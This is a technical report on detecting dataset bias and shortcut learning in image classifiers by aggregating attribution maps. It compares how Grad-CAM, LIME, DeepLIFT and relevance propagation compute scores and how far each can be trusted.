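# Finding dataset bias by aggregating image explanations, and how far the explanations can be trusted

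## Dataset bias, and why single explanations miss it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" and "zebra", or "tumour" and "no tumour". The class with the highest score is the prediction. The program receives the picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and learns the rule for turning them into scores from a training set, a large collection of pictures that are each labelled with the right answer. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The procedure measures only this match, so the model can use any feature that predicts the label, including ones that no person would accept as a reason.

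Dataset bias is a correlation in the collected data between the label and a feature that does not belong to the task. For example, a clinic may scan most of its sick patients on one machine. Often the feature is an artefact, which is something visible in the picture but unrelated to the task, such as a watermark, a ruler beside a mole or a black frame. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that predicts the label only because of dataset bias. Many papers call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was in fact watching his questioners' faces. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes even foundation models, which are trained on vast and mixed collections, as still vulnerable to such shortcuts.

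A shortcut works only while the correlation behind it holds, and it can fail badly in a new hospital or with a new camera. One way to look for shortcuts before that happens is to compute which pixels drove each prediction and combine the results over the whole dataset.

### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, formally distinguish spurious correlations from shortcuts. They list the features of an image, mark some as relevant to the task, and call a correlation spurious if it links the label to any other feature. A shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Their running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, and because this correlation exists in nature, even a random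 sample of photographs would reproduce it. If only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, that correlation would come from how someone collected the pictures. Both count as dataset bias in this report. Which features are relevant depends on what people want from the model and can't be determined from the images alone. Someone who wants to classify habitats, for example, would treat the water as relevant and the bird as irrelevant.

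A model can rely heavily on one perfect correlation in its training data and little on another. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) used training sets of breast MRI slices in which one unrelated property matched the label perfectly. In one set, all the tumour slices came from Caucasian patients and all the tumour-free slices from Asian patients. The test patients had no such link. When the matching property was the scanner's magnet strength, test accuracy was 52% and 55% for two standard network designs, roughly chance, so the models relied on it almost entirely. When it was ethnicity, menopause status or type of surgery, accuracy stayed between 69% and 77%, compared with 77% or more for models trained on randomly drawn patients, so reliance was modest at most. Part of this smaller gap may be due to less data, since the ethnicity set held fewer training images than the smallest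 random one.

Which biases a classifier learns depends on the model as well as the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same labelled sentence pairs. They then edited out each of ten surface features that correlated with the labels to see whether the predictions shifted. BERT depended on nine of the features and RoBERTa on six. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) had already compared two image classifiers on one photo collection and found that only one of them used a source tag printed on horse pictures.

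A model can also detect the unwanted feature without being biased by it. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026), Bender, Knopp and colleagues trained networks on scans made with light pulses and ultrasound, and the networks could tell without error which of two devices had made a scan. Yet their disease classifiers showed no notable bias between the devices as long as sick and healthy patients were evenly spread over both. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites similar clinical work, in which models often encoded age or sex but did not always make unfair predictions as a result.

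A model can also rely on a correlation that is absent from the developers' own dataset, because developers seldom train a model from scratch. They take one already trained on a large general collection and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own smaller dataset. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), Salman, Jain and colleagues trained a model on pictures in which dogs, but never cats, appeared with people. They then fine-tuned it on pictures of cats and dogs without people. The model remained highly sensitive to people, which nobody could have discovered by inspecting the second dataset. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) confirmed that models inherit bias in this way, and found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct it, often with little loss in performance. Searching the data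 alone therefore turns up some correlations that the model ignores and misses some reliance that came from earlier training, so an auditor has to examine the model.

### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of correct predictions on test images held back from training. In most projects, the training and test images come from a random split of one collection, so correlations in the collection also appear in the test set. If all the horse pictures and no others have a watermark, a classifier that detects only the watermark scores 100%. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, make the same point about validation sets, which developers use to choose between models. In the magnet experiment above, validation accuracy was 99% because the planted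 link was also present in the validation patients' data.

Accuracy can even rise as a model gets worse, if the test images share the training set's bias. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, took ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and assigned each class one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They varied the share of training images that followed this assignment. As that share grew, accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same scheme but fell on the original test images, so someone with only the compressed test set would have chosen the model that did worst on the originals.

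A test set with the correlation removed is not always enough. Müller and Berens (2026) give a counterexample in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, using a training set in which sex and diagnosis went together in 95% of the images. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 50%.

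| Test set | Network trained on the biased data | Network trained on rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79% | 88% |
| No link between sex and disease | 79% | 88% |
| Link reversed | 46% | 84% |

The 79% figure was already a sign of the reliance, but nobody could have recognised it without the second network for comparison. Only the reversed test set made the reliance clear.

Building a reversed or balanced test set requires knowing which feature to balance, and a shortcut that applies to few images may barely change the score on any test set. According to *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), a headline metric describes predictive performance, "not what evidence the model used". Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, added watermarks to a growing share of the zebra pictures in a horse-or-zebra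 training set. Test accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than 25% of the zebras carried the watermark, but combined explanations showed its influence from about 15%.

### Why reading maps one at a time fails

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, relevance map or heatmap, gives each pixel or region of one image a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Software usually draws the scores as a coloured overlay. The map is a local explanation, meaning it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a class or a whole dataset, for example "this model uses watermarks to recognise horses".

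Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that a linear model gives each feature the same weight for every input, so one explanation covers them all. A deep network, by contrast, may recognise one ship by its wheelhouse, another by its sails and a third by its bow, so readers can learn little about the next image from a single map. Even so, viewing maps one at a time had become the standard check in medical imaging by 2019. That year, Pfau, Young and colleagues objected in *Global Saliency* that such maps explain a model only image by image, and proposed aggregating them.

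The trouble with reading a sample of maps is partly arithmetic. If an artefact occurs in a fraction *p* of the images, a random sample of *n* images contains no example of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Take an artefact in 2% of the images and a patient reader who looks at 50 maps:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

If an artefact appears in 2% of images, a reader who checks 50 randomly chosen explanation maps has a 36% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 149 maps. These figures are optimistic because they assume that one sighting is enough. A single odd map is easy to dismiss, and the chance that at least two of the 50 images contain the artefact is only about 26%. The figures also assume that the map marks the artefact whenever it is present, but Hinns and Martens warn that explanations may not reveal a shortcut in every instance, even when the model uses it consistently. If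 the maps marked it half the time, the chance of missing it in 50 maps would rise to about 61%.

Sampling class by class helps when the artefact belongs to one class. With twenty classes of equal size, an artefact found in 2% of all images but confined to one class occurs in 40% of that class, and 50 maps from the class would almost certainly include it. But the auditor does not know which class to pick, and 50 maps from each class comes to 1,000. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) estimates that processing one map takes a person about as much effort as labelling the image by hand, when only one attribute is in question. An auditor who already suspected a particular artefact could therefore label the images for it with about the same effort.

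Maps of images without the artefact can also mislead the reader, because the model has to use something else there, and that may well be a legitimate feature. In the zebra experiment, the animals' eyes kept ranking high even in models that had learned the watermark. If 2% of images contain the artefact, a sample of 50 maps holds on average one that shows it and 49 reassuring ones. Readers can overlook the artefact even when the maps show it. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected maps for all 20 classes of their photo collection and missed the fact that one network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders. They noticed it only after a clustering program had sorted the maps.

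Some errors are caused by something missing from the image, which a map cannot show because it scores only the pixels that are there. When Hinns and Martens's classifier had learned only the watermark, it labelled every zebra without a watermark as a horse. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) instead trace predictions back to regions of the training images, and they report shortcuts based on small patches that conventional maps failed to expose.

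### From many maps to a tested claim

Aggregation is any procedure that turns many attribution maps into one dataset-level result. Methods differ a good deal in their details, but a full investigation has five steps.

1. Make the maps. The auditor runs an attribution method on every image of a class or dataset, or on a sample far larger than a person could read.
2. Put them on a common scale. Raw scores can differ in size from image to image, and a few maps with large numbers would swamp the rest. One remedy is to rank the regions within each image and keep only the ranks, as Hinns and Martens do. The price is that every image then has a top-ranked region, even one where no region mattered much.
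3. Aggregate them, by averaging, by clustering similar maps, or by comparison with the maps of another model.
4. Have a person name the pattern. The output of the third step is a bright region, a table of scores or a group of images. Somebody has to recognise it as a watermark or a ruler and judge that it does not belong to the task.
5. Test the named pattern. The auditor makes an intervention, which is a change to an image, a model or the training data, and checks whether the predictions change.

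The choice made at the third step limits what can appear at the fourth. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, argue that a single map for a whole dataset can hide patterns that occur in only some of the images, and they group the images first. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) argues that clustering can miss things too, because a program that sorts by the maps alone ignores the image content underneath them.

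Bender and colleagues' study follows most of this sequence. They trained disease classifiers on data with different degrees of correlation between device and diagnosis, then averaged each classifier's maps over a balanced test set. Without the correlation, the high scores were in the central tissue, where one would expect signs of disease. As the correlation grew stronger, the high scores moved towards the edges and the area above the skin, and at full correlation an arc appeared. The researchers could identify the arc because they had already catalogued the devices' noise patterns. They had also set the correlation themselves, so comparing the classifiers tested the effect of an intervention on the training data. An auditor who receives a finished model has neither the catalogue nor control over the training data.

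The procedure can raise a false alarm, in which the aggregated maps point to a feature that the model does not use. This happens when the maps lack faithfulness, meaning that they do not reflect what the model uses. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) describes a cat-or-dog task in which the models relied mainly on the features of one class. The maps for the other class looked valid at first because the scores were in sensible places, but a test that altered the high-scoring pixels did not confirm them.

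Aggregated maps can miss a shortcut that the model relies on. The maps may change with irrelevant conditions such as the random seed, so that no pattern builds up. If a watermark moves from corner to corner, averaging the maps by position may make it too faint to notice. Other shortcuts have no position. Magnet strength alters an entire MRI scan, in a way that Won and colleagues say is impossible to see by eye, and compression leaves traces all over a photograph. It is also hard to say which pixels a map should mark when the shortcut is the image's orientation. In another of Won and colleagues' training sets, the tumour slices were upright and the others upside down, and both networks reached 100% in validation but only 52% on the test patients.

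The intervention in the fifth step should expose a false alarm but not a missed shortcut, because it only tests shortcuts that have already been named. An audit that finds no shortcut is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds and confirms a shortcut.

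## How Grad-CAM, LIME, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation produce a map

The method an audit uses to make its maps limits what aggregating them can reveal. Grad-CAM, LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation all score parts of an image, but the scores measure different things.

Three of the four methods use a neural network's internal computations. The network computes class scores in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results to a learned constant and usually replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and a formula converts these scores into probabilities. Software can also work backwards through the layers to find the gradient, the rate at which a score changes when one of the numbers feeding into it changes slightly. Some of the earliest attribution maps showed the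 gradient at each pixel.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed *Grad-CAM* for convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. Each convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each place. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to large patterns, such as object parts, and its channels still record where those patterns occur. The method has four steps.

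1. Compute the gradient of the raw class score *y* with respect to every number in every channel Aₖ.
2. Average the gradients over the *Z* places in each channel. The average is the channel's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together and replace negative results with zero: map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j)).
4. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

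Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels with four positions each, and the class score is a weighted sum of the eight values. The gradients are then the weights.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient for channel 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient for channel 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
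| Grad-CAM map | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual contribution to the score | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 1 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2, so the map's top-left value is 1 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 4. But the 4 in channel 1 has a weight of zero in the class score, so changing it would leave the score at 2. Grad-CAM marks this place as the most important because it applies each channel's average gradient to all four places.

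*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identified this fault and proposed HiResCAM, which skips the averaging and multiplies each number in a channel by its own gradient. The last row of the table shows the result. Draelos and Carin proved that this row is an exact breakdown of the class score, apart from a constant, if the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every place in every channel.

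They then compared the two methods on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using two networks that they had altered to end in this way. Crowd workers looked at 250 pairs of maps and, for most classes, judged the Grad-CAM highlights larger and more focused on the object. For "person", 65% of the answers called the Grad-CAM map more focused and 22% the HiResCAM map. This focus on the object could hide a shortcut. In one photograph, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that it had also used other parts of the picture. For two lung findings in chest scans, however, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, so an auditor with only the Grad-CAM maps might have reported a shortcut that did not exist.

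The criticism doesn't apply to ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, which average each channel over all locations before the final layer. Every location in a channel then has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing and the two methods give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. Neither method has a guarantee for networks that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG.

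Even where the averaging is harmless, the maps are coarse. VGG's last convolutional grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a standard 224-pixel image. A thin ruler or small watermark blurs into its surroundings, but larger features still show up. When Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, the maps centred on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

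Two processing choices matter when the maps are combined. Step 3 discards negative values because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only what raises the class score, so an artefact that lowers the score does not appear in the map. Software also usually rescales each map to the range 0 to 1. Like the ranking described earlier, this hides how strong the evidence was. For example, a map with the values 4, 1, 0 and 0 then looks the same as one with 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0.

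### LIME

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hide parts of an image, record the class probability each time and work out which parts made the difference. A segmentation program first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A list *z* of ones and zeros describes each altered copy of the image, with 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a greyed-out one. LIME draws many such lists at random, runs the model on the altered copies and fits a linear formula to the results:

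g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

The fitted number wᵢ is the score of patch *i*. The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's probability for the altered copy and D(z) is the copy's distance from the original. The kernel width σ sets how quickly copies lose influence as more of the image disappears. To keep the explanation short, LIME scores only a limited number of patches (ten in Ribeiro and colleagues' image example), so a patch without a score may still have affected the probability.

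LIME's kernel width can determine whether a shortcut appears in the map at all. For example, a horse picture might have two patches, the horse and a watermark, and a model might need only one of them to recognise the class. In this example, D² is the number of hidden patches, and LIME uses each possible copy of the picture once.

| Visible patches | Probability of "horse" | Influence on the fit at σ = 1 |
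|---|---|---|
| Horse and watermark | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Horse only | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Watermark only | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.14 |

With a very wide kernel, all four copies count equally and each patch scores 0.40. The scores fall to 0.22 at σ = 1 and to 0.01 at σ = 0.5, because only the copy with both patches hidden shows that the model depends on them, and a narrow kernel gives that copy almost no influence. Both results are valid. Removing the watermark changes nothing near the original picture, but an auditor looking for shortcuts would still want to know that the watermark is enough by itself.

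The scores also depend on the segmentation. If the program puts the watermark and the grass behind it into one patch, they share one score. A bigger problem for aggregation is that patch boundaries follow the content of each image, so patch 7 in one image doesn't correspond to patch 7 in the next. Combining the maps therefore requires either matching patches by what they contain or replacing the superpixels with a fixed grid, which cuts across objects.

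Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that hiding patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". The same limit applies to the compression and magnet-strength shortcuts described earlier, which also affect the whole image. The model was not trained on pictures with grey patches, so it may respond to how unusual they look. LIME also chooses which patches to hide at random, so its scores vary between runs. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this as one of several sources of uncertainty in the method. LIME is slow as well. In 2016 it took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network, so a thousand maps would have taken a week. Hardware has improved since, but LIME still has to run the model many times per image, while the other three methods need roughly one forward and one backward pass.

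### DeepLIFT

The horse-or-watermark model is an example of saturation: one cue has already pushed the output to its ceiling, so the other adds nothing. Gradients fail in this situation too. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, demonstrate the failure with a tiny network that has two inputs and one hidden unit:

h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

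y = 1 − h

Let x₁ = 1 mean that the watermark is present and x₂ = 1 mean that the horse is present. When both are present, h is 0 and the output *y* is 1. Removing either one leaves *y* at 1, and both gradients are zero, so a gradient map would be blank.

DeepLIFT instead compares the image with a baseline input, a reference image that stands for the absence of the features, and divides up the difference between the two outputs. The contributions C satisfy

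Σᵢ C(xᵢ) = y(image) − y(baseline)

This property is called completeness, or summation-to-delta by Shrikumar and colleagues. To find the contributions, DeepLIFT replaces each gradient with a multiplier, which is the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. They call this the Rescale rule. DeepLIFT combines multipliers the same way gradients are combined, by multiplying them along each route through the network and adding the products.

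If the baseline for the tiny network has neither cue (x₁ = x₂ = 0), the sum inside the hidden unit goes from 1 at the baseline to −1 for the image, a change of −2, and *h* goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The hidden unit's multiplier is therefore −1 / −2 = 0.5. Each input enters the hidden unit with a weight of −1, and *h* enters the output with a weight of −1, so each input's multiplier is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Both inputs changed by 1, so the watermark and the horse contribute 0.5 each, which adds up to the output's rise from 0 to 1.

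The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline already contains the watermark, its output is already 1, so there is no difference to divide up and both cues get zero. Completeness holds for either baseline, so it can't be used to choose between them. In a real image, any pixel with the same value as the baseline gets a score of zero, so DeepLIFT with a black baseline cannot mark a black frame, even if the frame decides the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, call an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. A blurred baseline can also miss broad areas of uniform colour, because blurring hardly changes them.

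Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a baseline by asking what differences should be measured against, and in some cases computing scores for several baselines. DeepSHAP, an extension described in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), averages over many baselines, and its scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output. An auditor should use the same baseline or set of baselines for the whole dataset, because otherwise the scores in different maps measure differences from different baselines.

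The Rescale rule has a further weakness when the model needs two cues together. Suppose the output equals the smaller of two signals, 3 for the watermark and 2 for the horse. With a baseline of zero, the rule gives the horse a contribution of 2 and the watermark nothing. Combining many maps would reveal both cues if the horse signal is sometimes larger, but if the watermark signal is always larger, the watermark is missing from every map and any average of them. Shrikumar and colleagues propose the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative changes separately to reduce this problem.

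### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts from the class score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call this score the relevance of the output unit and pass it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, each unit *k* divides its relevance Rₖ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. For a unit *i* with output aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢₖ,

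Rᵢ = Σₖ (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) · Rₖ

The shares add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixel scores add up to the class score. The method therefore satisfies completeness without the user having to choose a baseline. Positive scores count for the class and negative scores against it.

The basic rule becomes unstable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. Inputs of 6 and −5.9 add up to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 would split into 60 and −59. A common remedy, the ε-rule, moves the sum in the denominator away from zero by a fixed amount ε, but this loses some relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used ε = 1 in the classification layers. With that setting, the unit in this example would pass back about 5.45 and −5.36, so only about 9% of its relevance would remain.

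The αβ-rule, which the same study used for the convolutional layers, treats positive and negative inputs separately. Writing zᵢₖ for aᵢwᵢₖ, with ⁺ and ⁻ for its positive and negative parts,

Rᵢ = Σₖ (α · zᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ zₕₖ⁺ − β · zᵢₖ⁻ / Σₕ zₕₖ⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives a positive-only rule, which passes relevance only to the inputs that raised the unit's output. For a unit with a relevance of 4 and inputs of 6 and −2, the three versions give quite different scores:

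| Rule | Relevance of the input of 6 | Relevance of the input of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | 4 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −4 |

Each row adds up to 4, so completeness does not favour any of them. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, sought a mathematical basis for choosing. They look for a root point, an input close to the original at which the function's value is zero. For an image classifier, this might be the same picture with the object blurred out. The score of pixel *p* is then the gradient at the root point, multiplied by the distance the pixel has moved from it:

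Rₚ = (∂f/∂xₚ at the root point) · (xₚ − root value of xₚ)

A good root point for a whole network is hard to find, so deep Taylor decomposition finds one for each unit and passes the scores back. Suppose the unit in the table computes max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. Its weighted inputs are 6 and −2, and its output is 4. If only x₁ is allowed to decrease, the output reaches zero at x₁ = 1. The score of x₁ is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, and that of x₂ is −1 × (2 − 2) = 0, the same as under the positive-only rule. So the positive-only rule does use a kind of baseline, the root point, but the user doesn't choose it.

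Montavon and colleagues also show that completeness guarantees little. Spreading the class score evenly over all pixels gives a complete map with no negative values, and so does putting the whole score on the first pixel. Relevance propagation does not always solve the saturation problem. In the two-cue network, the hidden unit's output is zero, so the basic rule passes it no relevance. The whole score of 1 stays with the constant in y = 1 − h, and the watermark and the horse get no relevance. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, without stabilisation, the original rules amount to multiplying each input by its gradient, apart from a scaling factor.

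For aggregation, the main choice is between signed and positive-only maps. Signed scores can cancel, so a region that scores 3 in half of the images and −3 in the rest averages to zero. Positive-only maps avoid this but omit evidence against the class. Some propagation rules also produce maps that hardly depend on the network's later layers. Relevance propagation is still used for bias detection, for example by Delzer and Bender, who grouped images by clustering their maps.

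### Maps for vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. In every layer, attention weights determine how much each patch takes from the others. LIME works on these models unchanged. Grad-CAM can work too if the software arranges the patch lists back into a grid, although Draelos and Carin's guarantee covers only convolutional networks. DeepLIFT's original rules cover weighted sums and functions of a single input, so it needs additional rules for attention, which multiplies computed values by one another.

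Sarpong and Commey name two methods as standard for transformers, based on a literature search that ended in April 2025. The simpler one, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention weights with a term for what each patch keeps of itself, then multiplies the results through the layers. Suppose that after this averaging, patch 1 draws 90% from itself and 10% from patch 2, while patch 2 draws 20% from patch 1 and 80% from itself. Over two such layers, patch 1 draws 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 17% from patch 2. The calculation doesn't use a class score, so an image gets the same map for "horse" as for "zebra". Attention is also an uncertain guide to what mattered, since different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction.

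The other method extends relevance propagation to the attention layers. It passes a class score back through the whole model, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. This method is the more suitable of the two for auditing one class.

### What to state before comparing two maps

Two correct maps of the same prediction can disagree because they answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share the same choices, such as the baseline and the way of hiding features. They propose a checklist of ten items to report, which is not an agreed standard:

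1. the model, the input and the exact output explained, such as the raw score or the probability of a named class;
2. what counts as a feature, and any clipping, smoothing or rescaling of the scores before display;
3. the baseline input, or the set of baselines;
4. what it means for a feature to be absent, for example greyed out or blurred;
5. the sampling design, or the path between baseline and image for methods that use one;
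6. which formal properties hold, such as completeness;
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty;
8. whether the map changes when someone randomises the model's weights or the training labels;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known failures that could apply in this setting.

The first five items largely determine whether a comparison makes sense. If one team averages clipped and rescaled Grad-CAM maps and another averages signed relevance maps, their results could differ widely even if both teams examined the same model on the same images.

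Auditors who combine maps also need to record the layer used and the structure of the network's final layers for Grad-CAM, and the rule used in each layer for relevance propagation. They should state whether each map explains the true class or the predicted one, because an average over both kinds would be hard to interpret. When a model mistakes a zebra for a horse, as Hinns and Martens's watermark model did, a "horse" map explains the mistake, while a "zebra" map explains the score for the true class.

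The table compares the four methods on the properties that matter most for aggregation.

| | Grad-CAM | LIME | DeepLIFT | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coarse grid, such as 14 × 14 | Superpixels | Pixels | Pixels |
| Negative scores | Removed | Kept | Kept | Kept or absent, depending on the rule |
| Total of the scores | Not fixed | Not fixed in general | Output minus baseline output | Class score, apart from losses to ε and constants |
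| Baseline | None | Grey patches | Chosen by the user | None chosen; implicit root points in deep Taylor decomposition |
| Randomness | None | Random copies | None with a fixed baseline | None |
| Match between images | By position | None without extra work | By position | By position |
| Weakness from the construction | Can mark unused places | Depends on segmentation and kernel width | Cannot mark what matches the baseline | Depends on the rule |

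## Averaging attribution over image regions

For a table of patient records, an auditor can average the absolute scores in each column, because the blood-pressure column means the same thing in every row. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) describes this average as a makeshift global explanation that many common tools offer, although local methods were not designed to provide one. In a set of photographs, however, pixel (40, 60) may show an eye in one, grass in the next and a watermark in a third, so its average score describes only a position. Before averaging, the auditor has to decide which parts of different images count as the same feature, which is known as the correspondence problem.

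The position of the relevant pixels is sometimes enough to reveal a bias. In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), average relevance maps from a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier, exposed the source tag on horse pictures mentioned earlier, because the tag was in the bottom-left corner. The model's average map for "boat" was brightest towards the bottom, where the water usually is, while a neural network's was brightest in the middle.

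Chest X-rays line up with one another better than photographs do. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, then averaged its maps over 100 X-rays from one system. The corners stood out in the average, but someone had to look at individual images to identify the cause, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

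Averaging by position fails when the artefact moves. Suppose a tag scores 8 but appears in a random corner of each image. Each corner then averages 2, which is less than the average of 3 for a head that scores 3 in the middle of every image. Laying the same grid over every image doesn't help, because grid cells are positions too. Achara and colleagues point out that aggregating regional scores over a dataset assumes that the shortcut is in a consistent place.

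### Choosing and scoring LIME explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to summarise a model without averaging its maps. Their submodular pick chooses a few explanations for a person to read, so that together they cover the important features with little repetition. It starts from a table W with one row per example and one column per feature, where Wᵢⱼ is the absolute LIME score of feature *j* in example *i*. The importance of a feature is

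Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The coverage of a set of examples is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the program adds one example at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

For example, suppose the eyes and mane each score 1 in three pictures, and only a watermark scores 1 in a fourth. The importance is √3 ≈ 1.73 for both the eyes and the mane, and 1 for the watermark. If the reader has time for two explanations, the program first picks one of the three similar pictures. The other two would add nothing, so it then picks the one with the watermark. Two randomly chosen pictures would include the watermark only half the time.

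Ribeiro and colleagues tested the submodular pick on text. Crowd workers chose between two classifiers, one of which relied on words that would not generalise. That classifier scored higher than the better one on the ordinary test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on newly collected documents (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers identified the better classifier more often when they read explanations chosen by the submodular pick than when they read randomly chosen ones.

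The picture example works only if a program can match the eyes in one photograph with the eyes in another. Matching is easy for text, since the same word gets the same column. LIME's superpixels have no shared columns, because their boundaries change from picture to picture. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing superpixels by colour or other properties but left this to future work. Colour alone would be unreliable, since it might group a white watermark with a zebra's white stripes.

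Even when the columns match, the formula for importance matters. van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, argued that Ribeiro and colleagues' formula favours common features. If "the" scores 0.01 in 10,000 documents, its importance is √100 = 10. A word that scores 0.9 in ten documents gets only √9 = 3. They proposed two alternatives:

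- Average importance divides the sum of a word's absolute scores by the number of documents in which it has a score. In the example, "the" gets 0.01 and the rarer word 0.9.
- Homogeneity-weighted importance multiplies the original importance by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is high if the word's scores are concentrated in one class and low if they are spread over many.

To compare the formulas, they deleted words from each document in order of global importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The original formula did barely better than deleting words at random, and its top-ranked words had no more effect than random ones. Both alternatives did better, with the average slightly ahead on a two-class task and homogeneity weighting ahead on a twenty-class task. They did not test images, but the same preference for common features would give a rare watermark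 a lower rank. Homogeneity weighting could partly offset this for a watermark confined to one class.

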